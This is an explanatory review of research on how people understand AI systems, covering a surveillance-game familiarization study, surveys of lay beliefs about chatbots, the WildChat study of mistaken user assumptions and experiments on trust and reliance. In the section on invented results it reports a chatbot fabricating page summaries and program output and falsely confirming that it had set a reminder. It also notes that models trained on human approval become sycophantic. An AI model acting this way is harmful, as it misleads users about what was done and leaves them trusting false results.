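Familiarization had a clearer effect on strategy than on quiz scores. Participants who had read the document or practised with the agent were more likely than the control group to send it after weapons (p = 0.021). The difference was greatest in the first two rounds, and the control group later moved towards the same strategy. Familiarization therefore seems to have helped participants learn sooner what they could also learn by playing. In interviews, 13 participants, nine of whom had read the document, said it was useful to know the agent's strengths and weaknesses, particularly its ability to avoid weapon damage.

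However, many participants took this division of risk too far. They classified targets themselves and left every weapon to the agent, which kept their own aircraft safe but limited their score under the scoring rules. A team earned 10 points per target, 5 per weapon, 70 for each health point the participant had left and 15 for each second remaining if it finished early. A participant who found all the targets and took no damage got 600 points for the targets and 700 for health. Such participants typically scored around 1,300.

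To score much higher, a team had to finish early, which required identifying every target and every weapon. The agent could not identify all the weapons alone in four minutes, so the participant had to risk some damage too. Finishing five seconds earlier added more points than losing one health point took away. Someone who lost five health points but finished 30 seconds early would lose 350 points for the damage and gain 450 for the time. The fastest team finished 84 seconds early, for a bonus of 1,260 points. But a participant who took damage and then ran out of time got no time bonus, and many lost more points from damage than they gained by finishing early.

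Bowers and colleagues conclude that the document led to an "over-fixation" on the cautious strategy. That seems right for players who could have earned both bonuses, but caution was less clearly a mistake for the rest. The document group's average score was about the same as the other groups', and in the last round it was the highest of the three. Its scores also varied less, with a standard deviation of 140 versus 236 for the control group and 253 for the practice group, although this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.184). On a real surveillance flight, a commander might well accept fewer outstanding missions in exchange for fewer bad ones.

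By contrast, trying the agent's Auto mode during practice, when nothing was at stake, made participants more willing to use it later, especially in the first two rounds. Eight of those who had practiced said it worked well, compared with two people in the other groups combined. Six people in the other groups said they hesitated to use Auto because they did not understand it and did not want to experiment during a scored round. The document described the rules, but eight readers said they needed one or two rounds before they could use the information.

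The practice group's understanding was shallower in some respects. Its members mostly described what the agent did and referred less to the processes behind its behaviour. They did best on the detour question, which they could answer by watching, but typically did not understand how the agent chose its targets. They also reported more effort and frustration than the other groups. Their use of Auto fell in the later rounds, so their early willingness to use it may have come from curiosity as much as from well-founded trust.

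Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a document with structured training and free exploration. This makes sense, since practice might give readers the confidence to use what they have read, but none of their groups received all three.

### Did the misconceptions cost points?

The average round scores were 1,275 for the control group, 1,287 for the document group and 1,295 for the practice group. These differences are not statistically significant, and the largest is only 20 points, the value of two targets.

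Familiarization may still affect team results. The groups were small and the scores varied widely, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful benefit or some harm. If the standard deviations describe differences between participants, a rough 95% interval for the effect of familiarization runs from about 135 points worse than the control group to about 175 points better.

The evidence linking misconceptions to results is even weaker. Bowers and colleagues do not report whether participants with higher quiz scores earned more points, or whether laypeople and experts differed in their round scores. The closest evidence they report is that participants with AI experience had the agent looking for weapons 25% of the time, compared with 35% for the others. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.192), but if it is real, the experts made less use of the sturdier aircraft.

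Some of the wrong quiz answers probably did no harm. The rule about crowded quarters applies only in Auto mode, and all three groups kept the agent in Priorities mode more than 70% of the time. A participant who chose the search area herself could be wrong about how the agent would have chosen it and still make the same decisions.

Other players did badly for reasons the quiz did not measure. Seven participants gave the agent so many waypoints that they neglected their own aircraft, and some of them failed a round. They may have believed the agent would go wrong without constant direction, in which case a misconception lowered their scores. But Bowers and colleagues suggest personality traits as a possible cause, and some people may simply like to be in control.

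### What a decisive follow-up would measure

To test whether beliefs carried over from earlier systems mislead AI experts, researchers would need to ask experts what they expect from the agent, and which earlier systems they have in mind, before telling them anything about it. They could then randomly assign experts and laypeople to one of two agents that look identical. One would behave like the systems the experts know, and the other would violate their expectations in specific ways. If carried-over beliefs are the problem, experts should do better than laypeople with the first agent, but no better or even worse with the second. If experts did worse with both, a better explanation would be that they didn't pay attention to the familiarization.

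The quiz would need more questions, and participants would have to take it before familiarization, after familiarization and after the mission. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each person's ability together. The method could help distinguish an expert who understands the agent poorly from one who missed a single obscure threshold.

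Researchers would also have to connect each belief to a decision and then to the score. For example, a participant who expects the agent to go to a distant cluster may stay near the closer target, and then find that the agent is heading for that target too. The software could record how often this happens. Researchers could then correct the belief for a random half of the participants and see whether their teams scored higher.

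Narayanan and Feigh, from the same university, have already used part of this design. Participants decided where to place food and a generator in a storm-struck city, with suggestions from two AI agents that were each right half the time. Some participants received instructions explaining that the agents could process the same information inconsistently and how this affected the agents' maps. Those with this accurate mental model made better placements over time, without becoming slower or reporting a greater workload. This is evidence that correcting beliefs about AI teammates can improve a team's results. Repeating the experiment with separate groups of laypeople and AI experts could show whether both groups benefit.

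Such a study would need many more participants than the surveillance experiment. If scores varied as much as they did in that experiment's control group, researchers would need about 90 participants per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 100-point difference. They would need even more to test whether familiarization helps laypeople more than experts.

The same researchers don't seem to have tested the explanation yet. Richard Agbeyibor, one of the paper's authors, planned to study the role of operators' background and experience, according to Georgia Tech's *PhD Proposal by Richard Agbeyibor* from December 2024. By November 2025, he had completed a surveillance experiment with multiple agents, in which greater transparency about the agents improved performance and made the teamwork smoother, according to Georgia Tech's *PhD Defense by Richard Agbeyibor*. The abstract of his thesis contains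 no finding about operators' background or experience.

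## What laypeople believe about how AI works

Some laypeople in the surveillance experiment thought that the agent was learning as they flew with it. Researchers have documented several other false beliefs about how AI works, mostly about chatbots. In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 US adults what an AI system does when it responds to a question. According to *How do people think AI works?* (2026), an analysis of the survey's public data, 45% answered that it looks up the exact answer in a database. Another 28% chose the answer that the analysis counts as correct, that it uses learned patterns to guess which words should come next. A further 21% thought that it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought that a person in the background writes each answer. Regular users did no better than anyone else, with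 27% choosing word prediction and 44% choosing the database.

The four shares add up to 100%, so respondents probably had no way to answer "I don't know". Someone picking at random would be right a quarter of the time, so few of the 28% who answered correctly may have known the answer. Guessing cannot explain why 45% chose the database, so many people do seem to picture one.

People can misunderstand how AI works without trusting it blindly. In the same survey, 51% knew that "hallucination" means that an AI makes things up, so at least 23% of respondents knew this but chose a wrong answer about how a chatbot responds.

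A newer survey suggests that little has changed. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* asked 5,154 US adults in July 2026 to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. The average score was 48%, about what guessing would produce if the only options were "accurate" and "inaccurate". Daily users averaged 49%, although 82% of them said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all respondents. Using a chatbot probably teaches people so little about how it works because retrieved and invented answers can look identical.

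### The database

People have good reasons to picture AI as a database. Searching for information is a top use of chatbots, according to Pew Research Center (2026), and search engines now put AI-generated summaries above their lists of links. In Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*, 65% of US adults said they saw these summaries at least sometimes.

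For *Where Information Comes From*, the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI) interviewed people in the US and India who use chatbots every week. One Indian interviewee called chatbots "nothing but a library". Most interviewees assumed that answers with links reflected the linked sources accurately, and few opened the links to check. One American felt no need to check the sources because checking was always possible. Interviewees mostly verified an answer when the stakes were high or when it contradicted what they already thought, so a wrong answer that fits a user's expectations can easily go unnoticed.

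The database belief also leads people to expect the wrong kind of error. A database normally returns nothing when it has no matching record, so people who picture one will take a precise answer as a sign that the record exists. But a language model can produce a precise date or the name of a court case even when its training data contained almost nothing on the subject. In the reliance rule, the database belief can raise b most on obscure questions, where the model is often weakest. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) also points out that beginners who think of a database cannot explain why the same prompt produces a different program the second time.

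### Scripts and hand-written rules

When the Searchlight survey asked how AI systems learn to write, 39% correctly chose reading huge amounts of text. A third thought programmers wrote rules for writing, and 23% thought people typed in answers to millions of questions. Older respondents were more likely to choose the rules.

They may have been remembering real systems. *Investigating the effect of Mental Models in User Interaction* (2024) lists hand-built dialogue systems and FAQ systems among the most common designs for question-answering programs. In a hand-built dialogue system, a designer writes the questions and replies in advance and arranges them in a tree. An FAQ system matches the user's question to a stored answer. The agent in the surveillance experiment also followed hand-written rules, so this belief would have been correct there.

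The belief is partly true even for chatbots, although the model composes its ordinary answers rather than selecting them from a list. Companies write standing instructions, and developers fine-tune models (train them further) on selected examples of instructions and good responses. Filters can also replace an answer. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes how filters in the official app of the Chinese company DeepSeek interrupt or overwrite responses on politically sensitive topics.

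People who think an AI follows a script will expect the same request to get the same result every time. They may test an assistant once, see it succeed and stop checking, or they may never ask for help with a task that no script would cover. Some people also type commands that do not exist. O'Brien and colleagues found five conversations in which users apparently tried to reset a chatbot, usually by typing "clear". One user got the reply "Understood!" and went on to a new topic, but the old debugging session was still part of the conversation and could affect later answers.

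People who work at technology companies can hold this belief too. *Designing Agentic Systems with People in Mind* (2025) describes a study by Michelle Brachman and colleagues with 24 participants from a large technology company. According to O'Brien and colleagues' summary, users commonly expected the assistant to choose its tools by fixed rules, such as a decision tree, but a language model made the choice. Someone who thinks a rule sends every sum to a calculator has no reason to check the arithmetic. The sample is too small and too unusual to show how common the belief is.

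### Learning from every correction

Correcting a chatbot often works, at least for the rest of the conversation. People can easily assume that the chatbot has learned something, since a human colleague who accepts a correction usually remembers it. Many of CNTI's interviewees gently chided a chatbot for a wrong answer and asked it to try again, and they were more patient with it than with news outlets.

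Believing that a correction is permanent causes problems in later conversations. Suppose an accountant notices that an assistant applies last year's tax rate, corrects the assistant, and tells her colleagues that the problem is solved. Like the Michigan voter's correction, hers applies only to her own conversation, so her colleagues may still get the old rate. They are worse off than before because they have stopped checking for a mistake they knew about.

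The same belief can make people share too little. For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 Chinese users, mostly students, about the memory features of chatbots. Some imagined that their chats went into the model's training, and one worried that this happened "from the very beginning". This idea often heightened worries that private information would reach other users. Some participants withheld or disguised details, or refused to use the feature. An assistant that lacks a relevant detail will probably give worse advice. The caution has some basis, since companies can store chats and train later models on them, but a message does not change the model as soon as someone sends it.

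### Remembering everything or nothing

Lin distinguishes three places where a chatbot product can hold information. The parameters contain a compressed, imperfect record of the training data. The context is the text the model is currently working from, including the conversation so far, and has a maximum length. Outside the model, the product may keep logs, user profiles or documents and insert parts of them into later conversations. Whether a chatbot "remembers" something therefore depends on where the product stored it and whether it is put back into the context.

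People tend to think chatbot memory is simpler than it is. A substantial group of the people Zhang and colleagues interviewed thought that memory lasted for only one conversation, so some users opened a new chat when the chatbot got stuck on a flawed instruction. This works well if the product has no memory feature. If the product has saved the instruction as a note, however, the new chat may begin with the same flaw, and the user will look for the cause elsewhere.

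The opposite mistake, assuming that a chatbot remembers earlier conversations, appears in the chat logs that O'Brien and colleagues studied. One person opened a conversation by mentioning "code that you and i were working on earlier" and grew frustrated when the chatbot lacked the background. Another explained that a laptop had died during an earlier conversation about physics. The chatbot offered to continue that conversation, although it had no access to it. A user who accepts such an offer may leave out facts, thinking the chatbot already has them.

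AI experts do not necessarily know what a particular product remembers. One of the 18 interviewees, an AI researcher, had never used the memory function.

### Websites, files and tools

It is usually hard to show that a user was wrong about a chatbot's abilities, because products differ and change often. O'Brien and colleagues avoided this problem by studying a chatbot whose configuration was public. The WildChat dataset contains over a million conversations people had with this chatbot between April 2023 and May 2024. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models but could only receive and return text. It could not search the web, open files, run programs or recall earlier conversations.

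The researchers used language models to screen 11,429 English-language conversations containing Python code. They then annotated 754 candidates by hand, with a model's suggested labels in view, and found 450 in which a prompt presupposed an ability that the chatbot lacked. They sorted these into eight types:

| Type | What the user seemed to assume | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | The chatbot can open a link or look at a website | 221 |
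| Algebra | It works like a calculator | 85 |
| Code execution | It can run a program | 84 |
| Non-text output | It can produce a picture, plot, sound or video | 62 |
| Session memory | It can recall an earlier conversation | 8 |
| Local machine access | It can act on the user's computer | 7 |
| Continuous training | It knows about software newer than its training data | 6 |
| Clear session | A typed command wipes the conversation | 5 |

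Some conversations belong to more than one type. The 450 make up about 4% of those screened, but this is not the share of users with false beliefs, because the screening missed some cases and some users may have been testing the chatbot or pasting in homework without thinking about what it could do. The users were anonymous, and WildChat's creators think that most had some connection to information technology. We therefore cannot tell from the logs what laypeople in particular believe, although they probably don't know more about these limits than people in the IT community.

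Some of the resulting mistakes wasted the user's time. One user gave a link to a weather dataset and asked for a program to analyse it. The chatbot could not open the link, so it wrote code for columns called "Month", "Day" and "Hour", which the file did not have. When the program failed, the chatbot told the user to check that the dataset had loaded correctly. A user who believed the chatbot had seen the file would look for the fault in her own data.

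### How invented results keep a belief alive

A clear refusal could have corrected many of these users immediately, but most did not get one. O'Brien and colleagues searched the replies for phrases such as "I cannot" and found an explicit refusal in only 138 of the 450 conversations (30.7%). This count does not include indirect admissions, such as a note that the code might need adjusting to the real website.

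In other cases, the chatbot added a caveat, gave a program instead of the requested result, or answered without saying how it got the answer. It also made up the "key points" of a page it had not opened and presented invented output as the result of running a program. When one user asked for a reminder to call someone in two days, the chatbot confirmed that it had set one, though it had no way to do so. A person relying on it could have missed the call.

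Refusals were most common when users asked for pictures and other non-text output (62.9%) and much rarer when users assumed the chatbot had internet access (25.3%). O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because a text-only chatbot can easily invent a summary of a web page but cannot fake an image. Part of the gap arose because they left out image requests if the user seemed happy to receive a program instead, which raised the refusal rate for the rest.

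Users who assumed the chatbot had internet access met with fewer refusals than those who asked for non-text output, and they were more likely to repeat their assumption in another conversation. The researchers used internet addresses as a rough stand-in for individual users. Of the 144 users who assumed internet access, 26 (18%) did so in at least two conversations, while none of the 62 who asked for non-text output did so again in another conversation. One possible explanation is that users can easily see when a picture is missing, but may take an invented summary as proof that the chatbot read the page. This fits the assembly-line game, where workers learned from seeing the result of each choice. But the logs cannot rule out that users who failed to get a picture left for another service.

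Users did catch some of the chatbot's fabrications. One objected that it had summarized an article as if it were about a different topic. That user evidently knew the article's topic, but people often ask for a summary because they haven't read the original, which makes such a mistake hard for them to notice.

Asking the chatbot about its abilities is not a reliable way to check them. In one conversation about a chess-like game, the chatbot reported numbers that it attributed to a random function. It called them "purely hypothetical examples" only after repeated questioning. Other users refused to believe the chatbot's correct statement that it could not do something, which is understandable because its statements about itself are often wrong.

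### Is "guessing the next word" the right answer?

The Searchlight analysis treats word prediction as the correct account of what a chatbot does. Yet the first of the six misconceptions in Lin's taxonomy is that language models are "just autocomplete". According to Lin, each misconception starts from something true and then blurs at least one of four distinctions:

- what developers train a model to do and what the finished product does
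- the whole range of outputs that a model has learned to produce and the particular output that a user sees
- information in the parameters, in the context and in storage outside the model
- being competent at a task and being an agent with beliefs and intentions

| Misconception | What is true in it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Models are just autocomplete | Developers first train them to predict the next piece of text | Further training and tools change what the product can do |
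| Models give the average of the internet | Training captures common patterns in a huge body of text | Prompts and settings affect how bland the output is |
| Models only memorize their training data | They sometimes reproduce passages word for word | Most output recombines patterns from many sources |
| Models remember everything about the user, or nothing | Parameters stay fixed during use, and some products store notes | The answer depends on where the product keeps information |
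| Safety training is a removable filter on a neutral model | Some products do have separate filters | Safety training changes the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge |
| Models think like humans, or understand nothing | They do many tasks without a human-like mind | Skill at a task is not evidence of beliefs or feelings, and their absence does not make the skill trivial |

Lin's paper is an argument and does not measure how many people hold each belief. Lin also finds these ideas among researchers and policymakers, so the taxonomy is not specific to laypeople. The last row takes a side in a philosophical dispute, but the belief it describes can affect how people react to a model's mistakes. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) summarizes a study in which people with a computing background treated a nonsensical answer as an error and carried on. Novices thought the model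 had done it of its own accord, which they found uncanny.

The taxonomy and the survey are compatible, since Lin does not deny that language models predict text. "Guessing what words should come next" was the best of the survey's four answers and a useful correction to the database belief. It becomes a misconception when someone treats it as a full description of the product. For example, a person who reasons that a text predictor cannot know this morning's news might under-rely on a chatbot by never asking it for news it could have searched for. Lin cites a test in which GPT-4 was still predicting text, but adding retrieved information to its prompts improved its factual accuracy by 32.6% to 49.0%.

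Some people who chose the database option in the survey may have been thinking of web search, and none of the other three options fit better. The question therefore needs another option, such as "it writes a reply from learned patterns, sometimes after searching the web".

Some evidence suggests that teaching people how language models work affects their decisions as well as their survey answers. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed some laypeople a short video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions, and showed others no video. The machine version explained how the models generate text. In the second of two experiments, 604 participants then answered eight difficult factual questions with the help of prepared AI responses, half of which contradicted themselves. The machine video made participants less likely to go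 along with the self-contradictory responses. This is encouraging, but a reader can spot a contradiction without outside knowledge. Even someone who knows that the model is predicting words would find a consistent, well-written falsehood much harder to catch.

### Beliefs that have become partly true

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that several of their eight types would not count as misconceptions about a current assistant that can browse the web or run code. In July 2023, while WildChat was still collecting its logs, OpenAI gave paying ChatGPT subscribers the option of letting GPT-4 run Python programs. For the rest of the collection period, the belief that "it can run my code" could be true or false of GPT-4 depending on the chat window.

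Web search has made the database belief partly true. An assistant that searches does retrieve information, but it still composes the answer and can misstate what it found. It may also answer without searching. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) describes a typical procedure in which the model decides whether to use a tool, then writes an answer using any result the tool returned. In the tests for *AgentHabit* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and the Qwen models searched the web more often than the GPT and Gemma models did. A user who knows that her assistant can search may therefore wrongly assume that it looked up a particular answer.

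Memory features have also made the belief that chatbots learn from their users partly true. A saved note can carry a user's correction into her later conversations, but not into those of a colleague with a separate account. The belief that chatbots remember nothing is now false for many products.

Now that some AI systems can access files, underestimating what they can do may be more dangerous than overestimating it. A WildChat user who overestimated a chatbot by asking it to copy code to the clipboard lost only a moment. Someone who underestimates a coding agent by relying on a ".gitignore" list to keep it out of private files may expose them.

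O'Brien and colleagues recommend that products show their abilities outside the conversation, for example with icons or a standard specification sheet. They suggest that marking the abilities a product lacks may matter more than marking those it has, because users tend to assume it can do more than it can. Icons would show what an assistant can do, but not whether it used a tool for a given answer. For that, users would need a record of its searches and program runs beside the answer, generated by the software that ran them, not by the model.

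## What laypeople expect AI to be good at

Users rarely see how an AI system produced an answer, so they judge its abilities by how well it answered earlier questions, how hard the task looks and how sure the reply sounds. Each of these can mislead them. Most of the evidence comes from people recruited on online platforms without being selected for training in AI, so most of them were probably laypeople.

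### Better than people across the board

In a January 2023 experiment for *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Markelle Kelly and colleagues had 203 Mechanical Turk workers answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and the score of either another person or an "AI system". The researchers had chosen AI models that were about as accurate on each topic as the people in the comparison, so the AI's actual accuracy would not have justified a higher estimate.

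A third of the participants never learned any real scores. On average, they rated the AI 3.0 points higher than themselves, and another person 0.8 points higher. The other participants saw the real scores after every set. They adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. By the end, they still rated AI models above equally accurate people, by about 0.6 points for the more accurate models and about 0.2 points for the less accurate ones.

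The study tested early language models such as UnifiedQA. Anyone who expects a leading chatbot in 2026 to beat most people at the same questions is probably right. The more lasting result is likely to be that participants were slow to correct their expectations and kept favouring the AI after seeing evidence that it was no better.

However, Castelo and colleagues found in 2019 that people discount an algorithm's advice on tasks they regard as subjective, even where algorithms often do better than humans. According to *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), this finding comes from four lab experiments with more than 1,400 participants in total and two field experiments with more than 56,000. A person may therefore overrate an AI on facts but underrate it on matters of taste.

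### Skill at one thing, skill at others

Kelly and colleagues also wanted to know whether people think of an AI as having one general ability or several separate ones. They described each estimate with a simple model:

perceived score = f(perceived ability − perceived difficulty)

The function f turns the difference into a score from 0 to 12, with some random variation. A participant expects a high score if she thinks the AI is capable or the questions are easy for it. She has a single estimate of the AI's ability in one version of the model and a separate estimate for each topic in the other.

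The version with separate abilities predicted participants' later estimates better, so people notice strengths and weaknesses. But they expected an AI's abilities to be much more alike across topics than a person's, although the real scores were about equally related for both. With the less accurate AI models, for example, participants first underestimated the scores in mathematics and video games. After one set on each topic, they lowered their estimates for all four topics, including the two that were already too low. Their estimates were still too close together after 16 sets. This is a milder form of the belief that an AI is equally accurate on everything, which made the person in the worked example lose 12.5 points.

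A newer experiment used tasks closer to how people use chatbots. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images with the same simulated AI. The researchers wrote its outputs in advance, with a fixed accuracy for each task. Participants whose estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 percentage points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. So someone who thinks a chatbot corrects grammar with 90% accuracy, instead of 70%, would initially expect its travel plans to be 6 to 8 points more accurate.

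Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as a departure from rationality. That seems too strict, since it was the same system each time and a system that does one thing well often does others well too. The larger problem is that people revised their estimates in the right direction but only about half as fast as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, prescribes. Those estimates were also the main influence on whether they accepted the AI's output. Participants with higher AI literacy expected more accuracy from the start.

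Still, people who see how an AI does on one task change their expectations for only some other tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked online participants to estimate how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. Participants then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, participants kept their original estimate. For instance, seeing a right answer about a television sitcom had little effect on how well they expected the model to do arithmetic.

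Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model to predict when people would revise their expectations of an AI after seeing it answer a question. Its predicted chance of a revision averaged 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. People often assumed that related questions required the same skill, and were sometimes wrong. For example, Llama 2 correctly tracked which positions three football players held after a series of swaps. Participants who saw this became more confident that it would solve a nearly identical puzzle, but it got that puzzle wrong.

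### Why a more capable model can do worse

Vafa and colleagues illustrate the danger with two imaginary models. The first can do only arithmetic. The second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. A user soon learns that the first model fails outside arithmetic, so she uses it only for arithmetic and gets only right answers. If she concludes from the second model's successes that it can do all mathematics, she will use it for all three subjects. If she asks the same number of questions on each, a third of her answers will be wrong, even though the second model is more capable than the first.

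Her loss depends on how costly mistakes are. In the assembly-line game, where a mistake cost four times what a right answer earned, the threshold for accepting was 80%. If a mistake costs 99 times what a right answer earns, the threshold is 99%.

The researchers scored eight real models on how well people's predicted beliefs matched the models' actual answers, giving wrong answers more weight as mistakes became more serious. At a threshold of 50%, GPT-4 had the highest score of the eight (0.569). At 99%, it had the lowest (0.379), below much smaller models such as Alpaca (0.392).

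At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the model on the questions it gets wrong. People apparently doubted GPT-4 only slightly less than Alpaca on those questions, and software predicted these beliefs from a single earlier answer. The score is also adjusted for how many questions a model gets wrong, so making fewer mistakes did not improve GPT-4's score. The result suggests that people may find a stronger model's remaining mistakes harder to anticipate. It does not show that using GPT-4 would do more harm overall, and nobody has shown that the ranking holds for current models.

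### Hard for people, hard for AI

When people judge how difficult a task is for an AI, they tend to start from how difficult it is for them. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this "human projection" and describe it with a formula:

perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × real difficulty for the AI

If λ is 0, the person judges the AI on its own terms, and if λ is 1, she judges it exactly as she would a human. Projection also affects what she learns from each answer. As she would with a human, she takes a failure on an easy question as a sign of low ability and a success on a hard one as a sign of high ability.

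To test this, the researchers used 414 multiple-choice questions from international school mathematics tests. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for online participants. It was about as accurate on questions people found hard as on those they found easy. Other participants then predicted how ChatGPT or a randomly chosen person would do. For every 10-percentage-point drop in human accuracy on a question, they lowered their prediction by 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. Participants also lost more confidence after failures on easy questions than on hard ones, as the theory predicts.

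People therefore seem to project difficulty onto AI about half as strongly as onto other people. This fits the trivia experiment, where participants expected other people to do badly on sets the participants had found hard, but predicted similar AI scores whether they had found a set hard or easy.

In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux measured how projection affects decisions. People got 78% of the easier tasks and 23% of the harder ones right, while the AI got 66% of each. The best policy was to give the easier tasks to people and the harder ones to the AI. With equal numbers of each, that would get 72% right, compared with 66% for using the AI for everything. Participants made 60 delegation decisions, learned the result of each, and then chose a final policy.

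For 59 participants, the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot. Of these, 34% ended up using it for everything, perhaps reasoning that an AI so good at hard tasks must also be better at easy ones. Only 15% of the 58 participants who worked with a nameless "black box" did the same. Of those with the human-like AI, 55% chose the best policy, compared with 73% of those with the black box. The human-like design may also have raised trust directly, so projection may not explain the whole difference. Still, many participants chose wrongly even with money at stake and after seeing dozens of results.

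Projection can also make people trust an AI too little. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) reviews evidence that people judge what an AI can see by their own eyesight. When an object detector misses something that looks obvious to them, they tend to distrust it and underestimate its reliability.

### Long, fluent and confident answers

Users can also judge an answer by how it is written. A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers, which roughly indicate how likely it is to be right, but users normally see only the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared these probabilities with people's judgments. Across the main experiments, 301 participants read questions with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated how likely each answer was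 to be correct.

The researchers calculated the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The models' own probabilities gave 75% to 78%, but the confidence of participants who read the ordinary explanations gave only 59% to 60%. The models' probabilities contained useful information about reliability, but participants got little of that information from the explanations.

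Participants also thought the answers were more accurate than they were. This may reflect the choice of questions, because the researchers deliberately included many on which the models' confidence was low, and the models answered only 50% to 63% of the selected questions correctly. Someone who correctly believes that a chatbot usually answers everyday questions well would look overconfident on such a set. This objection does not apply to participants' difficulty in telling right answers from wrong ones.

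In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how certain they sounded. People trusted answers with long explanations most and answers with no explanation least. GPT-3.5's long explanations typically had 115 words and its short ones 34. The extra words did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones, as they scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with none. Companies may have encouraged long explanations by training models on human ratings, since people tend to prefer detailed answers.

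Participants understood phrases such as "I am not sure". When the researchers looked only at responses whose wording matched the model's confidence, participants' estimates were closer to the truth, but their own answers were no more accurate. They could recognize a doubtful answer but didn't know enough to replace it with a better one, the limit Inkpen and colleagues point out.

Explanations and links can affect decisions in different ways. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers and a response from a fictional assistant called Theta. Participants did not know that Theta was right half the time. The table's last column averages participants' accuracy over Theta's right and wrong answers.

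| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Even so, the best result was only slightly above the 50% that participants would have got by accepting every answer.

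Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link to a source. When Theta was wrong, even those who clicked answered correctly only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. More careful people may click more often, which could explain the difference.

Some explanations contradicted themselves. One response gave Brazil more than two thirds of South America's population, then listed populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained a contradiction, so differences between the questions may explain part of this gap.

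Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answered correctly. Many of the AI's wrong answers probably matched what participants already believed, which would explain why they accepted wrong answers more often than right ones when the answers were shown on their own. People may over-rely on AI less often on questions where their first guess is better.

### The belief that machines are objective

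Laypeople also tend to think that AI decides by reason while people decide by feeling. In *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026), 100 participants rated either a typical AI or a typical person on a scale from 1 (feeling) to 9 (reason). The average rating was 8.35 for the AI and 4.33 for the person.

The researchers then tested whether this belief affects behaviour. They offered 626 participants 10 cents out of a dollar, supposedly from another player who would keep the remaining 90. If a participant refused, neither player got anything. When participants thought the other player was an AI, 49.2% accepted, compared with 37.5% when they thought it was a person. Those who saw the other player as more rational were more likely to accept.

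These ratings are good evidence that participants held this belief, but its effect on the game is less certain. They may not have expected an AI to be fair, or may have seen no point in punishing one. They also rated the other player after making their choice, so the ratings may partly be justifications for it.

A trained AI system can be biased without having feelings, because its outputs depend on its data and on what its developers reward in training. A chatbot trained on human approval can learn to flatter or agree with users. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) examines this tendency. On one set of questions that implicitly asked for approval, expectations of emotional support were 94% for human replies and 58% for AI replies. The language models' assumptions about what users wanted resembled what people expect from each other. Someone who describes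 a quarrel to a chatbot and asks who was right could therefore get the reassurance a friend would give and mistake it for a neutral verdict.

### Rejecting an AI after seeing it fail

People can also give up on an AI too soon. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* describes a 2015 report by Dietvorst and colleagues that people became especially reluctant to use an algorithmic forecaster after seeing it perform, even when they had seen it beat a human. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. Biswas and colleagues cite work by Richardson and colleagues in which one algorithm's poor performance also made people less willing to use unrelated ones.

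The kind of mistake an AI makes affects whether people want to use it. Dreyfuss and Raux ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions and sometimes misunderstands them. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, an answer about where to install the seat is useless, but a person might make the same mistake. An answer about brands of baby food is just as useless and much stranger. The researchers showed 905 current or expecting parents real answers that other parents had rated equally useless. Of those who saw the more understandable mistakes, 49% then chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the stranger ones. Few parents in either group went on to use the chatbot (3.3% and 1.3%, respectively). Dewey answered most questions well, so the parents who were put off probably missed useful advice.

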